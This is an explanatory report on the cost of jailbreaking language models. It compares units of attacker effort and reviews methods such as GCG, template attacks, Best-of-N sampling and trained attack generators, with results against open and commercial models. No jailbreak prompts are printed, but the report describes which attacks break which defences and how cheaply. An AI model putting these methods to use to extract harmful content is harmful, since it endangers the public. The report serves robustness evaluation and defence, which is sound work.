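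The cost of breaking a model with GCG is 20 times higher for Qwen2.5-7B than for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but much of the increase comes from running a bigger model. Qwen2.5-7B has about 15 times as many parameters, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as many operations, regardless of how well the model resists attacks. The larger model was also more robust to GCG, whose success rate fell from 99% to 73%. But the template attack's cost rose less than threefold and its success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, so an attacker who can choose between the two would use the template.

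Safety training had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further to resist harmful requests. This training raised the cost of PAIR by 43% and of the template attack by 16%, but it made the model more vulnerable to GCG. Within ten steps, GCG broke 36% of requests on the original model and 67% on the safety-trained version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which are very different from the strings GCG finds. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have reported an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to GCG.

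Later training can also undo earlier protection. The developers of Tulu 3 released a version after each of its three training stages, which taught the model first to imitate example answers, then to give answers that people prefer, and finally to solve tasks with checkable solutions. Breaking half of the requests with templates took 52.4 TFLOPs after the first stage, 40.9 after the second and 25.7 after the third, which produced the version users would normally get. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same overall pattern on a second set of 100 requests, though some of those also appear in HarmBench.

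#### How much of the compute is the judge's?

The formulas behind these figures include the judge, but the figures are too low for the text lengths stated in the paper, which imply about 32 TFLOPs per judgement. The template attack broke half of the requests on the smallest model with 8.2 TFLOPs, a quarter of the compute for one such judgement. The figures can't simply omit the judge, because ten replies from a model that small would take only about 2.5 TFLOPs. They fit a judge that uses at most about 8 TFLOPs per call, or about 500 tokens. This may be because the testers shortened each request to 1,000 characters and each reply to 1,500 before passing them to the judge.

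At 8 TFLOPs per call, the judge would account for about 70% of the template attack's compute on Qwen2.5-7B and only 4% of GCG's. An attacker who checks the replies by hand doesn't need a judge, so GCG would take roughly 55 times as much compute as the template attack, instead of 17 times. GCG takes more compute either way, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the attacker uses a judge.

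#### What FLOPs mean for an attacker

FLOPs don't depend on the chip or on how well the software is tuned, so laboratories can compare results. They also convert easily into time and money, which shows how little these attacks cost. An H100 can perform almost 1,000 TFLOPs per second at its peak. Even at a tenth of that speed, 400 TFLOPs take about four seconds and cost about a fifth of a cent at $2 an hour. Such a small saving wouldn't affect an attacker's choice between these attacks. The differences matter to testers, who run attacks on thousands of requests, and would matter more to attackers if the target were much larger.

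Outsiders usually can't calculate FLOPs for commercial models because developers don't publish parameter counts. He and colleagues add that a single total doesn't show which resource is scarce. Two attacks may use the same number of FLOPs while one sends the target ten prompts and the other a thousand, but the second is far more likely to get its user banned.

### Dollars

An outsider can measure the cost of attacking a commercial model from the API bill. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by the price of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They used the developers' APIs, so they tested the safeguards around each model as well as the model itself.

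The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical and have an obviously harmful purpose. To check that the models normally refused, the team first sent every request ten times with no attack. Claude Fable 5 answered none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

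The team then assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

#### Screening 1,500 attacks

Running 1,500 attacks with 360 requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts. Timm and colleagues instead tested in three stages and dropped an attack for a given model and domain as soon as it missed the threshold.

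| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage took 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 prompts, a ninth of the full number, and only the attacks that passed it needed more prompts. An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

A sample of eight requests is enough for the first stage. An attack that the judge would score as successful on 75% of requests in the long run has less than a 3% chance of failing this stage, while one with a 10% success rate has only a 0.5% chance of passing. Some mediocre attacks pass, including about one in five of those with a 30% success rate, but the later stages remove them. A 75% threshold at the first stage would reject more strong attacks by chance than the 50% threshold does.

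#### Checking the judge

To count as a jailbreak, a reply had to pass three automated checks: whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To test these checks, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. The automated results matched their labels for 89.0% of the replies. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of actual jailbreaks.

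Those error rates come from labels the team had partly revised. Reviewers rechecked the 84 replies on which the judge and the human labelers disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. Because they did not recheck the replies on which both agreed, the revision could only improve the judge's score. The change was modest, as the error rates before the revision were 2.9% and 28.5%.

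Because the judge misses almost a quarter of real jailbreaks, the 75% rule is much stricter than it looks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, and one that worked on 95% would fail. The judge probably misses fewer of the clear, detailed replies that a strong attack produces. Even so, the leaderboard is more likely to undercount universal jailbreaks than to overcount them.

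The effect could be largest in biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any model, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For those two, filters are probably an important reason, since both systems blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model replied. But the judge's errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks.

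The validation also can't show how many jailbreaks the judge misses on the most robust models. Of the 600 replies, 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of those 200 was a successful jailbreak according to the final human labels.

#### What the prices mean

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues divided the amount they spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks they found, which gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages imply total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000.

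FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains and reports finding no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The expert did far better than random search. Of the 500 hand-built attacks, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random attacks. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model. None of them, however, was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

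An average price is an odd measure for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what someone would spend by trying attacks one at a time and stopping at the first that proves reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that survives needs 103 tests in total, including those eight. That is the number needed to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that only just reaches 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger. If a share s of candidates survives the first test, the average is

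attempts per candidate = 8 + s × 95.

Say that an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates survive the first test, one candidate in 50 is universal and the redundancy factor is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and spends

$0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 = $131.

An attacker who skipped the quick test and ran all 103 attempts on every candidate would spend about $770.

The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost of breaking a model when the successful attacks are close variants of one another. This is debatable, because someone who draws attacks at random from the same pool will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar. The factor makes more sense as a measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has than as an estimate of what an attacker would spend.

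For Grok 4.5, the estimates range from $102 for chemical requests to $206 for cyber, with biology again the exception. Without the quick test, the cyber estimate is $954. The launch statement gives $24 for cyber, using the simple average. The three cyber figures are all estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in the same model with the same toolkit, but the highest is 40 times the lowest. The order of the models was more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their estimate, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

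#### Why a lower bound is no guarantee

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate an average cost per jailbreak. They instead report that finding one would cost more than about $14,000. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If an event never happens in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 failures, at most about 0.3% of random attacks are universal, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one.

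The bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers would spend much less. If 0.3% of attacks worked, one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first 100 attempts, at less than a third of the average cost. The bound also depends on how much testing the team did, since ten times as many failed attacks on the same models would have raised it about tenfold. The report gives the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The headline claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold therefore compares a measured price with a bound set by the size of the test.

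More importantly, the bound only applies to attackers who draw from FAR.AI's pool of fixed attacks. The leaderboard excludes iterative attacks, which would have been too expensive to run across so many variants and requests. Timm and colleagues write that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The top two models were therefore not tested against the attacks most likely to break them, and an iterative attack might succeed for much more or much less than $14,000. The results for the weaker models are firmer, because adding more kinds of attack can't raise the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

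The prices also leave out labour. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took specialists to build, and according to the launch statement they are not market prices. They don't reflect the risk of being caught either. Someone who sends thousands of prompts about weapons from a normal account may lose access well before finishing the search.

The measured cost of breaking a model can also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI ran these tests in June and July 2026 and plans to add new models as they come out. A developer could change the cost overnight by adding a new filter, and a provider that halved its API charges would make its model look half as robust under this measure.

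### Expert hours

A skilled person can study a defence, notice what triggers it and change their approach, which a fixed pool of attacks can't do. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that for some models this time rose about 40-fold within six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute still broke every system it tested.

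Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a single time for a whole model would be misleading. Developers seem to have put most of their effort into preventing the misuse they fear most. Davies also reported that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that the gains in robustness came from investment in safeguards rather than greater intelligence. This fits FAR.AI's results, in which flagship models released within months of each other differed enormously in how hard they were to break.

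The institute ran its 2026 cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, so those tests don't update these times. The published figures are still for models from 2025. Both safeguards and attackers' tools have improved since then.

At $100 an hour, the specialist rate used earlier, 7 hours cost $700, a twentieth of FAR.AI's lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures come from different models and tests, so we can't conclude that an expert could break either model for $700. But the gap illustrates why the high cost of random search is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

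Expert hours are the hardest of the four units to reproduce. Few people have the necessary skill, and those who do get faster as they learn a developer's defences, so a team's second test of the same model would benefit from the first. Luck also matters. If a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak at any moment and needs 7 hours on average, one search in 20 would end within about 22 minutes, and one in 20 would take more than about 21 hours. A single result of 7 hours could therefore come from a model that usually takes twice as long or half as long. Luck can't easily explain a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but without repeated tests, a rise from 5 hours to 7 would be very weak evidence of greater robustness.

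### Choosing a unit

The best unit for measuring how hard a model is to break depends on what limits the attacker. Someone with a single account on a closed service can send only a few queries, but someone attacking a downloaded open model can send as many as the hardware allows, so compute and skill matter more.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Exposure to rate limits and detection; easy to count on any model | Length of prompts, the attacker's own computing, work done in advance |
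| FLOPs | All the computing, independent of hardware | Labour, waiting time and bans; usually unknown for closed models |
| Dollars | The API bill, in a form that outsiders can compare with a budget | Skill, the cost of building tools, changes in API prices |
| Expert hours | Judgement and adaptation to a particular defence | Computing costs, differences between experts, luck in a single search |

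All four measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, which an attacker has to do only once. A universal jailbreak that cost $278 to find and is then used for 1,000 requests adds about 28 cents to each. If its finder publishes it, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

The units also don't measure what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that produces a crude insult and one that produces a working cyberattack can take the same effort to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for the severity of software flaws. A developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first needs to know both how severe each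 one is and how much effort it takes to find.

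## Finding attacks with fewer steps and queries

Much of the computation in a search for an attack is wasted. The search may start from a poor point, target a wrong label that the classifier will never choose, or continue on an input it will never break. Researchers have been reducing this waste on image classifiers for years. With language models, a tester can often save more computation by doing less to improve the prompt and sampling more replies.

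### Cutting waste on images

Testers usually run PGD several times from random starting points, because one run may fail where another succeeds. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested whether some starting points work better than others on a given model. They nudged each image to shift the classifier's scores in a random direction, for example lowering "cat" and raising "dog", and started the attack from there. On 11 defended models, successful attacks came more often from some directions than others, and the favoured directions differed between models. On some models, even starting by raising the correct label's score helped, perhaps because those defences distort the gradient.

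Adaptive Auto Attack uses random directions in its first run, records which ones worked and favours similar ones in later runs. Compared with random directions, this lowered accuracy under attack by less than 0.2 percentage points for seven of 11 models in a partly different test set. The effect was much larger for one defence, whose classifier was 42.52% accurate with random directions, 40.01% with the learned ones and 55.47% with the reverse of the learned ones.

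The attack also drops images on which it is unlikely to succeed. Before each new run, it ranks the images by loss and drops a growing share of those with the lowest loss, eventually 97%, while the remaining images get more steps. (FAR.AI's staged screening applies the same idea but drops weak attacks instead of images.) A dropped image counts as robust, so dropping images on which the attack could have succeeded would make the classifier look safer than it is.

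On 47 defended models, Adaptive Auto Attack needed on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks. It also reduced every model's accuracy slightly further than AutoAttack did, by about 0.1 points on average. But on four of the defences it needed only 1.4 to 2.7 times fewer forward passes. The makers of all four had badly overstated their robustness. One had reported 77.68% accuracy under attack, which Adaptive Auto Attack reduced to 0.89%. The average speed-up therefore overstates the savings on the defences that most need testing.

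#### Attacking fewer wrong labels

The minimum-margin attack, which Gao and colleagues proposed as a cheaper alternative to AutoAttack, tries only three wrong labels in its fastest version, with 20 steps each, where AutoAttack tries nine with 100 steps each. It begins with the wrong label that the classifier considers likeliest on the original image and stops as soon as it succeeds. At each step it tries to reduce the margin

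margin = z_y − z_t,

where z_y is the classifier's score for the correct label and z_t its score for the wrong label under attack. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. PGD's usual loss only pushes down the probability of the correct label, which is a slightly different aim. A classifier that gives "cat" 40% and spreads the rest thinly over many labels is still right, while one that gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 46% is wrong.

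The table shows how long each attack took on two sets of small images, and how accurate it left an adversarially trained classifier.

| Attack | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 60 s, 51.14% | 166 s, 57.68% |
| Minimum-margin, 3 labels | 126 s, 46.69% | 332 s, 49.15% |
| Minimum-margin, 5 labels | 182 s, 46.34% | 587 s, 48.69% |
| Minimum-margin, 9 labels and 100 steps | 1,421 s, 46.11% | 4,431 s, 47.29% |
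| AutoAttack, fuller version | 5,970 s, 46.12% | 25,116 s, 47.36% |

On the photographs, the three-label version took about 2% as long as the fuller AutoAttack and overstated accuracy by 0.57 points. On the house numbers, it overstated accuracy by 1.79 points, enough to rank two similar models in the wrong order. The nine-label version did not overstate accuracy and was four to six times faster than AutoAttack.

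The most likely wrong label isn't always the easiest for an attack to reach, especially when there are many labels. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, on which AutoAttack failed but an attack aimed at the 18th or 52nd most likely label succeeded. For each of the 100 most likely wrong labels, the paper's method, MALT, divides the gap between that label's score and the correct label's score by the size of the gap's gradient. The result estimates how much the attack must change the image to close the gap. MALT then targets the nine labels with the lowest results. It needs 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In the paper's experiments, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more.

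#### Replacing the slowest member of an ensemble

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) sped up AutoAttack by replacing one of its four attacks, an improved version of PGD that targets nine labels in turn. The replacement searches for the smallest change to an image that flips its label. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, moves the image to where the label should change, and repeats this until the label changes. It then shortens the change, and resumes the earlier steps if the original label returns. Because it doesn't run for a fixed number of steps, it finishes quickly on easy images.

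On six defended models, the new ensemble computed 1.3 to 2.9 times fewer gradients than AutoAttack. It was at least as strong on five of them, but on the sixth it left accuracy at 68.4%, compared with 67.6% for AutoAttack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried running their attack first and keeping all four original attacks. This made the ensemble up to twice as fast, despite the extra attack, because the slower attacks ran only on images that had not yet been fooled. This arrangement is the better choice for a tester who worries about reliability, since the original attacks are still run on every image where the new one fails.

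Which attack in AutoAttack is slowest depends on whether computation is measured in gradients or seconds. The black-box attack computes no gradients, but it took 3,768 seconds on its own in the timings by Gao and colleagues. *MixedNUTS* (2024) left out this attack and another slow one when estimating how close images were to being misclassified, because on its classifiers the two rarely succeeded on images where the faster attacks had failed. It still included both in its final robustness test.

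More recent methods reduce computation in other ways. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes an attack that reuses earlier results for some layers instead of recomputing every layer at every step. Choosing which layers to skip at each step is hard, because a 20-step attack on a 50-layer network has 2^1,000 possible schedules. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a method that took 100 iterations to get results comparable to those AutoAttack gets in 4,900.

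### Cheaper token searches

An attacker targeting a language model has no short list of wrong labels to aim for, but researchers have tried to reduce the computation in each step of a token search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient that GCG uses to shortlist tokens with a predicted one and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. In the GCG step analyzed earlier, however, the gradient took only 2% of the computation, and checking candidates took the rest. At that ratio, a tester would also have to check far fewer candidates to save much computation.

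Other papers look for better search algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) used automated research to discover new token-search attacks and compared how well they make a model output random target tokens under a fixed budget of 10^17 FLOPs. This is a fair test of the search itself, but an algorithm that does better on it won't necessarily find more jailbreaks.

### Dividing a budget between search and replies

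A language model normally chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful reply the next. Standard GCG optimizes the prompt over hundreds of steps but then samples only one reply. Generating that reply uses less than 0.01% of the total compute.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat an attack as a way of dividing a fixed budget between improving the prompt and drawing replies. (This is a separate study from Beyer's work on cheap tests that predict expensive ones.) In slightly simplified form, the attacker's problem is to choose T and n_1, …, n_T so as to

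maximise the highest harm score among all replies,

subject to Σ_t (cost of search step t + n_t × cost of one reply) ≤ B.

T is the number of search steps, n_t is the number of replies sampled at step t, and B is the budget in FLOPs. A judge gives each reply a harm score from 0 to 1. Standard GCG samples one reply at the last step and none before it. Best-of-N does no search and samples one reply to each randomly altered prompt.

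#### When another step is worth it

Suppose one reply in 50 to a prompt is harmful. A tester who draws one reply sees a harmful one 2% of the time. A tester who draws 100 sees at least one with probability

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%.

In the study, one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B used as much compute as about 92 replies. If 2% of replies are harmful, a tester with enough compute for 192 replies could draw them all and have a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, or take one more search step and draw 100. To do equally well, the step would have to raise the share of harmful replies from 2% to about 3.8%, which is a large increase to expect from changing a single token.

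Drawing many replies is a good use of compute only once harmful ones are reasonably common, which they are not for a well-defended model. If only one reply in 100,000 is harmful, the 23,000 replies that a tester could draw with the compute for 250 GCG steps would include a harmful one only 21% of the time. If the 250 steps raised the share to one in 50, drawing another 100 replies would produce a harmful one 87% of the time.

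#### The experiment

Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used BEAST, which builds a string of tokens while tracking several candidates, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts in ordinary language. The fifth attack, REINFORCE-GCG, is a version of GCG that also learns from a judge's scores. Two of the models had no special protection. The other two were a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers to produce gibberish in response to unsafe content, and a Llama 2 model trained to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

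The team ran the attacks in the usual way, saved every intermediate prompt and sampled replies to each one. Generating these replies, more than 5 billion tokens in all, took a lot of compute, but the team could then work out how well any division of the budget would have done. They compared sampling all the replies at the end, spreading them evenly over the search and concentrating them in the last few steps. All three did much better than sampling a single reply, and the differences between them were small.

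One search step took as much computing as generating 35 replies for PAIR, 45 for BEAST, 92 for GCG, 322 for AutoDAN and 392 for REINFORCE-GCG. Taking fewer steps and sampling 100 to 200 replies matched the harm achieved by the standard attacks with the least computing. In the best cases, this reached the same success rate with about a hundredth of the computing, or raised the success rate by 37 percentage points with the same computing. PAIR gained less because it already collects a reply at every step.

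With GCG, the success rates were:

| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra refusal training | 6% | 37% |

Under GCG, Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply and less robust with 50. With 100 requests, though, gaps of 7 and 8 points could easily be due to chance. REINFORCE-GCG gives better evidence that extra replies can change a ranking. It succeeded on 37% of requests for both models with one reply, but on 84% for Gemma and 68% for Llama 3.1 with 50. Under PAIR and BEAST, the extra replies didn't change which model was more robust.

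#### Why so many steps achieve little

Beyer and colleagues also compared the prompts from each stage of a search. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the search went on. The other attacks often did about as well with their first prompt as with their last. GCG's later prompts mostly just made refusals rarer. When the model complied, its replies were about as harmful at the end of the search as at the start. Much of the apparent success of iterative attacks may therefore come from making more attempts rather than from improving the prompts.

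Search can still help. Without any attack, 1,000 replies from Llama 3.1 were enough to break 65% of the requests. The team then tried a version of GCG that aims to make the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, instead of pushing the model towards a fixed opening. Five steps of this and 50 replies broke 64%. If these steps take as much computing as ordinary GCG steps, the total is equivalent to 510 replies, about half the computing needed for 1,000. On Llama 2, 1,000 plain replies broke only 9% of requests, while a full GCG search and 50 replies broke 37%.

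### Limits of the saving

The budget equation leaves out the judge, which must check every extra reply. The large judge discussed earlier takes about 32 TFLOPs per reply, so checking 100 replies would take about as much computing as ten GCG steps. That is much less than a full search of 250 steps, but it would cancel much of a hundredfold saving. A tester could use a smaller judge if it were accurate enough.

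Drawing more replies also saves computing but requires more queries. GCG searches on a model that the attacker runs privately, so the attacker may need to send the result to a commercial service only once. Sending it 100 times gives the provider 100 chances to notice. All four models in the study were open and had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best way to divide computing between searching and drawing replies could be quite different for a large commercial system.

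A tester may be able to estimate an attack's success rate over many attempts without making them all. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts per request from only 100. Measuring each request's success rate p and calculating 1 − (1 − p)^1,000 is unreliable when successes are rare. If p is really 0.2%, a tester has an 82% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts and would then predict none in 1,000, although the chance of at least one is 86%.

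Feng and colleagues instead estimate how p varies across the whole set of requests, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Their prediction for N attempts, based on n, is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where ASR@n is the success rate after n attempts and α comes from the fitted curve. The smaller α is, the more slowly the remaining requests give way. With a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

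They tested this on three attacks (two of which used trained attack generators), two models and two judges. The error averaged 1.66 percentage points and was about 6 at most, while the obvious approach had an average error of 12.04. The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts, as in the comparison by He and colleagues. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than one of the attack generators on the first attempt but better by the 15th.

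#### Who is at risk from a rare reply

Rare harmful replies matter to a developer because many people use the same model. If a model gives a harmful reply to one in 100,000 requests of some kind, and users make 10 million such requests, it will give about 100 harmful replies. A test that samples one reply per request would almost certainly miss the problem.

A low success rate is a bigger obstacle for an attacker with a long task. If the task needs ten correct answers in a row and each reply has a 2% chance of being good enough, the chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is about one in 10^17. An attacker who can retry each stage and recognise a good answer needs about 500 replies on average, which is feasible on a private copy of an open model. But someone who needs a model's help with a dangerous task may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and drawing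 more replies doesn't solve that. For this kind of misuse, a prompt that works most of the time is far more useful than one that works one time in 50, even though the second will usually succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

#### More replies, more false alarms

Every extra reply also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies. If such errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would have a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. A tester who stopped at the first flag would then report a false jailbreak.

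Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 replies that their judge had flagged as harmful. Only 59% of the flagged replies from the standard attacks were actually harmful, and the figure was 54% when the judge had flagged only one of many replies to a request. Correcting for this reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 32% to 25% with one reply per request, but only from 65% to 62% with 50 replies. The second drop is smaller because the judge had usually flagged several replies to the same request. If each flag is right 54% of the time and the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of three flags is right.

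The errors may not be independent, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose corresponding author Leo Schwinn also worked on the sampling study, compared judges with 6,642 human labels. On some requests, several judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Three flags may then reflect the same mistake, so the corrected figure of 62% could still be too high.

In the same study, four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This understates their accuracy in a real test, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, while most replies in a real test are plain refusals, which are easier to judge. But the flagged replies determine the success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

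*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Judges can repeat the same mistake, so a careful tester would also have a person read some of the replies. Reading three replies for each of 300 requests, at a minute per reply, would take 15 hours.

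## Training a model to generate attacks

An attack generator is a model trained to write attacks, so that a new request needs no new search. An iterative attack, by contrast, starts again with every request and discards most of what the last search found. Most of the generator's computation happens during training, when it learns from thousands of attempts which prompts tend to work. Once trained, it can write an attack in a second or less. Early examples from 2024 include AdvPrompter and AmpleGCG, which was trained to write strings like those GCG finds.

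### The break-even point

Whether training pays off depends on how many requests the tester has:

break-even number of requests = training cost / (cost of a searched attack − cost of a generated attack)

Suppose training a generator takes 200 GPU-hours and each attack it generates takes 0.01. Finding an attack by search takes 0.48, about as much as the six-attack test by Beyer and colleagues used per request. The generator saves 0.47 GPU-hours per request, so the savings equal the training compute after 200 / 0.47, or about 425 requests.

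For 300 requests and one model, searching takes less compute than using a generator, 144 GPU-hours compared with 203. For four versions of the model, searching takes 576 GPU-hours and the generator takes 212, if one generator works on all four versions.

The formula also holds only if both methods find the same weaknesses. If the search succeeds on 60% of requests and the generator on 40%, testing with the generator costs less but makes the model look safer than it is.

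### Learning from a judge's scores

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). The generator takes a harmful request and writes a short attack prompt. The target replies, and a judge gives the reply a harm score from 0 to 1. Training then makes the generator more likely to write prompts like those whose replies scored high, and less likely to write prompts like those whose replies scored low. The cycle repeats with a new batch from the improved generator. The method needs only the target's replies, so it also works on a system with filters.

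For each target, the team trained a generator on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others. The table shows the share of those 40 on which each attack succeeded within 512 attempts.

| Target | AmpleGCG | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 25% | 72% |
| The same with an added filter | 0% | 20% | 57% |

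AmpleGCG probably did badly because it learned from a fixed set of attacks and got no feedback from these targets.

IHO needed 11 attempts to reach a 30% success rate, compared with 56 for GCG, 71 for Jailbreak-R1 (another trained generator) and 416 for PAIR. Limbach and colleagues estimate that writing those prompts took 237 TFLOPs for IHO, about 16,100 for Jailbreak-R1 and 91,600 for PAIR. The last two figures look 75 times too high, because the calculation multiplies the computing needed to write a full prompt by 75, apparently the number of steps in a different attack. Without that factor, Jailbreak-R1 needs about 215 TFLOPs, slightly less than IHO. IHO's advantage over Jailbreak-R1 is that the target and the judge run 11 times instead of 71.

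These figures don't include training. Over six cycles, the generator wrote at least 92,160 attacks, or 1,536 for each training request. Writing, answering and scoring one attack on a 7-billion-parameter target took about 1.27 seconds on an A100, an older data-centre chip. At that speed, collecting the training data would take about 33 GPU-hours, not counting the time needed to update the generator.

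Writing the attack took 0.27 of the 1.27 seconds needed for each attempt. At that total time per attempt, the 0.01 GPU-hours in the break-even example would allow about 28 attempts per request. Making all 512 attempts would take 11 minutes per request and raise the break-even point from 425 requests to about 670.

The number of queries needed can be a bigger obstacle than the computing. OpenAI suspended the team's account during preliminary experiments, even though the team had a research grant for red-teaming access. The team then switched to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind an undisclosed filter. A generator trained against that model succeeded on 85.0% of requests within 128 attempts, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1.

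### Writing many prompts and training on the best

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts without any training. An ordinary language model is given either a harmful request or a safety policy, which defines a whole category of harm. It then writes a thousand or more prompts in parallel. Smaller surrogate models, which the tester can run freely, answer each prompt several times. A judge scores the answers, and only the best prompts go to the real target.

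For 200 HarmBench requests, the method used 200,000 prompts and 2 million surrogate replies, but sent the target model at most 30 queries per request. It succeeded on 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was lower for newer models, at 70.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14.0% for GPT-5 with low reasoning effort.

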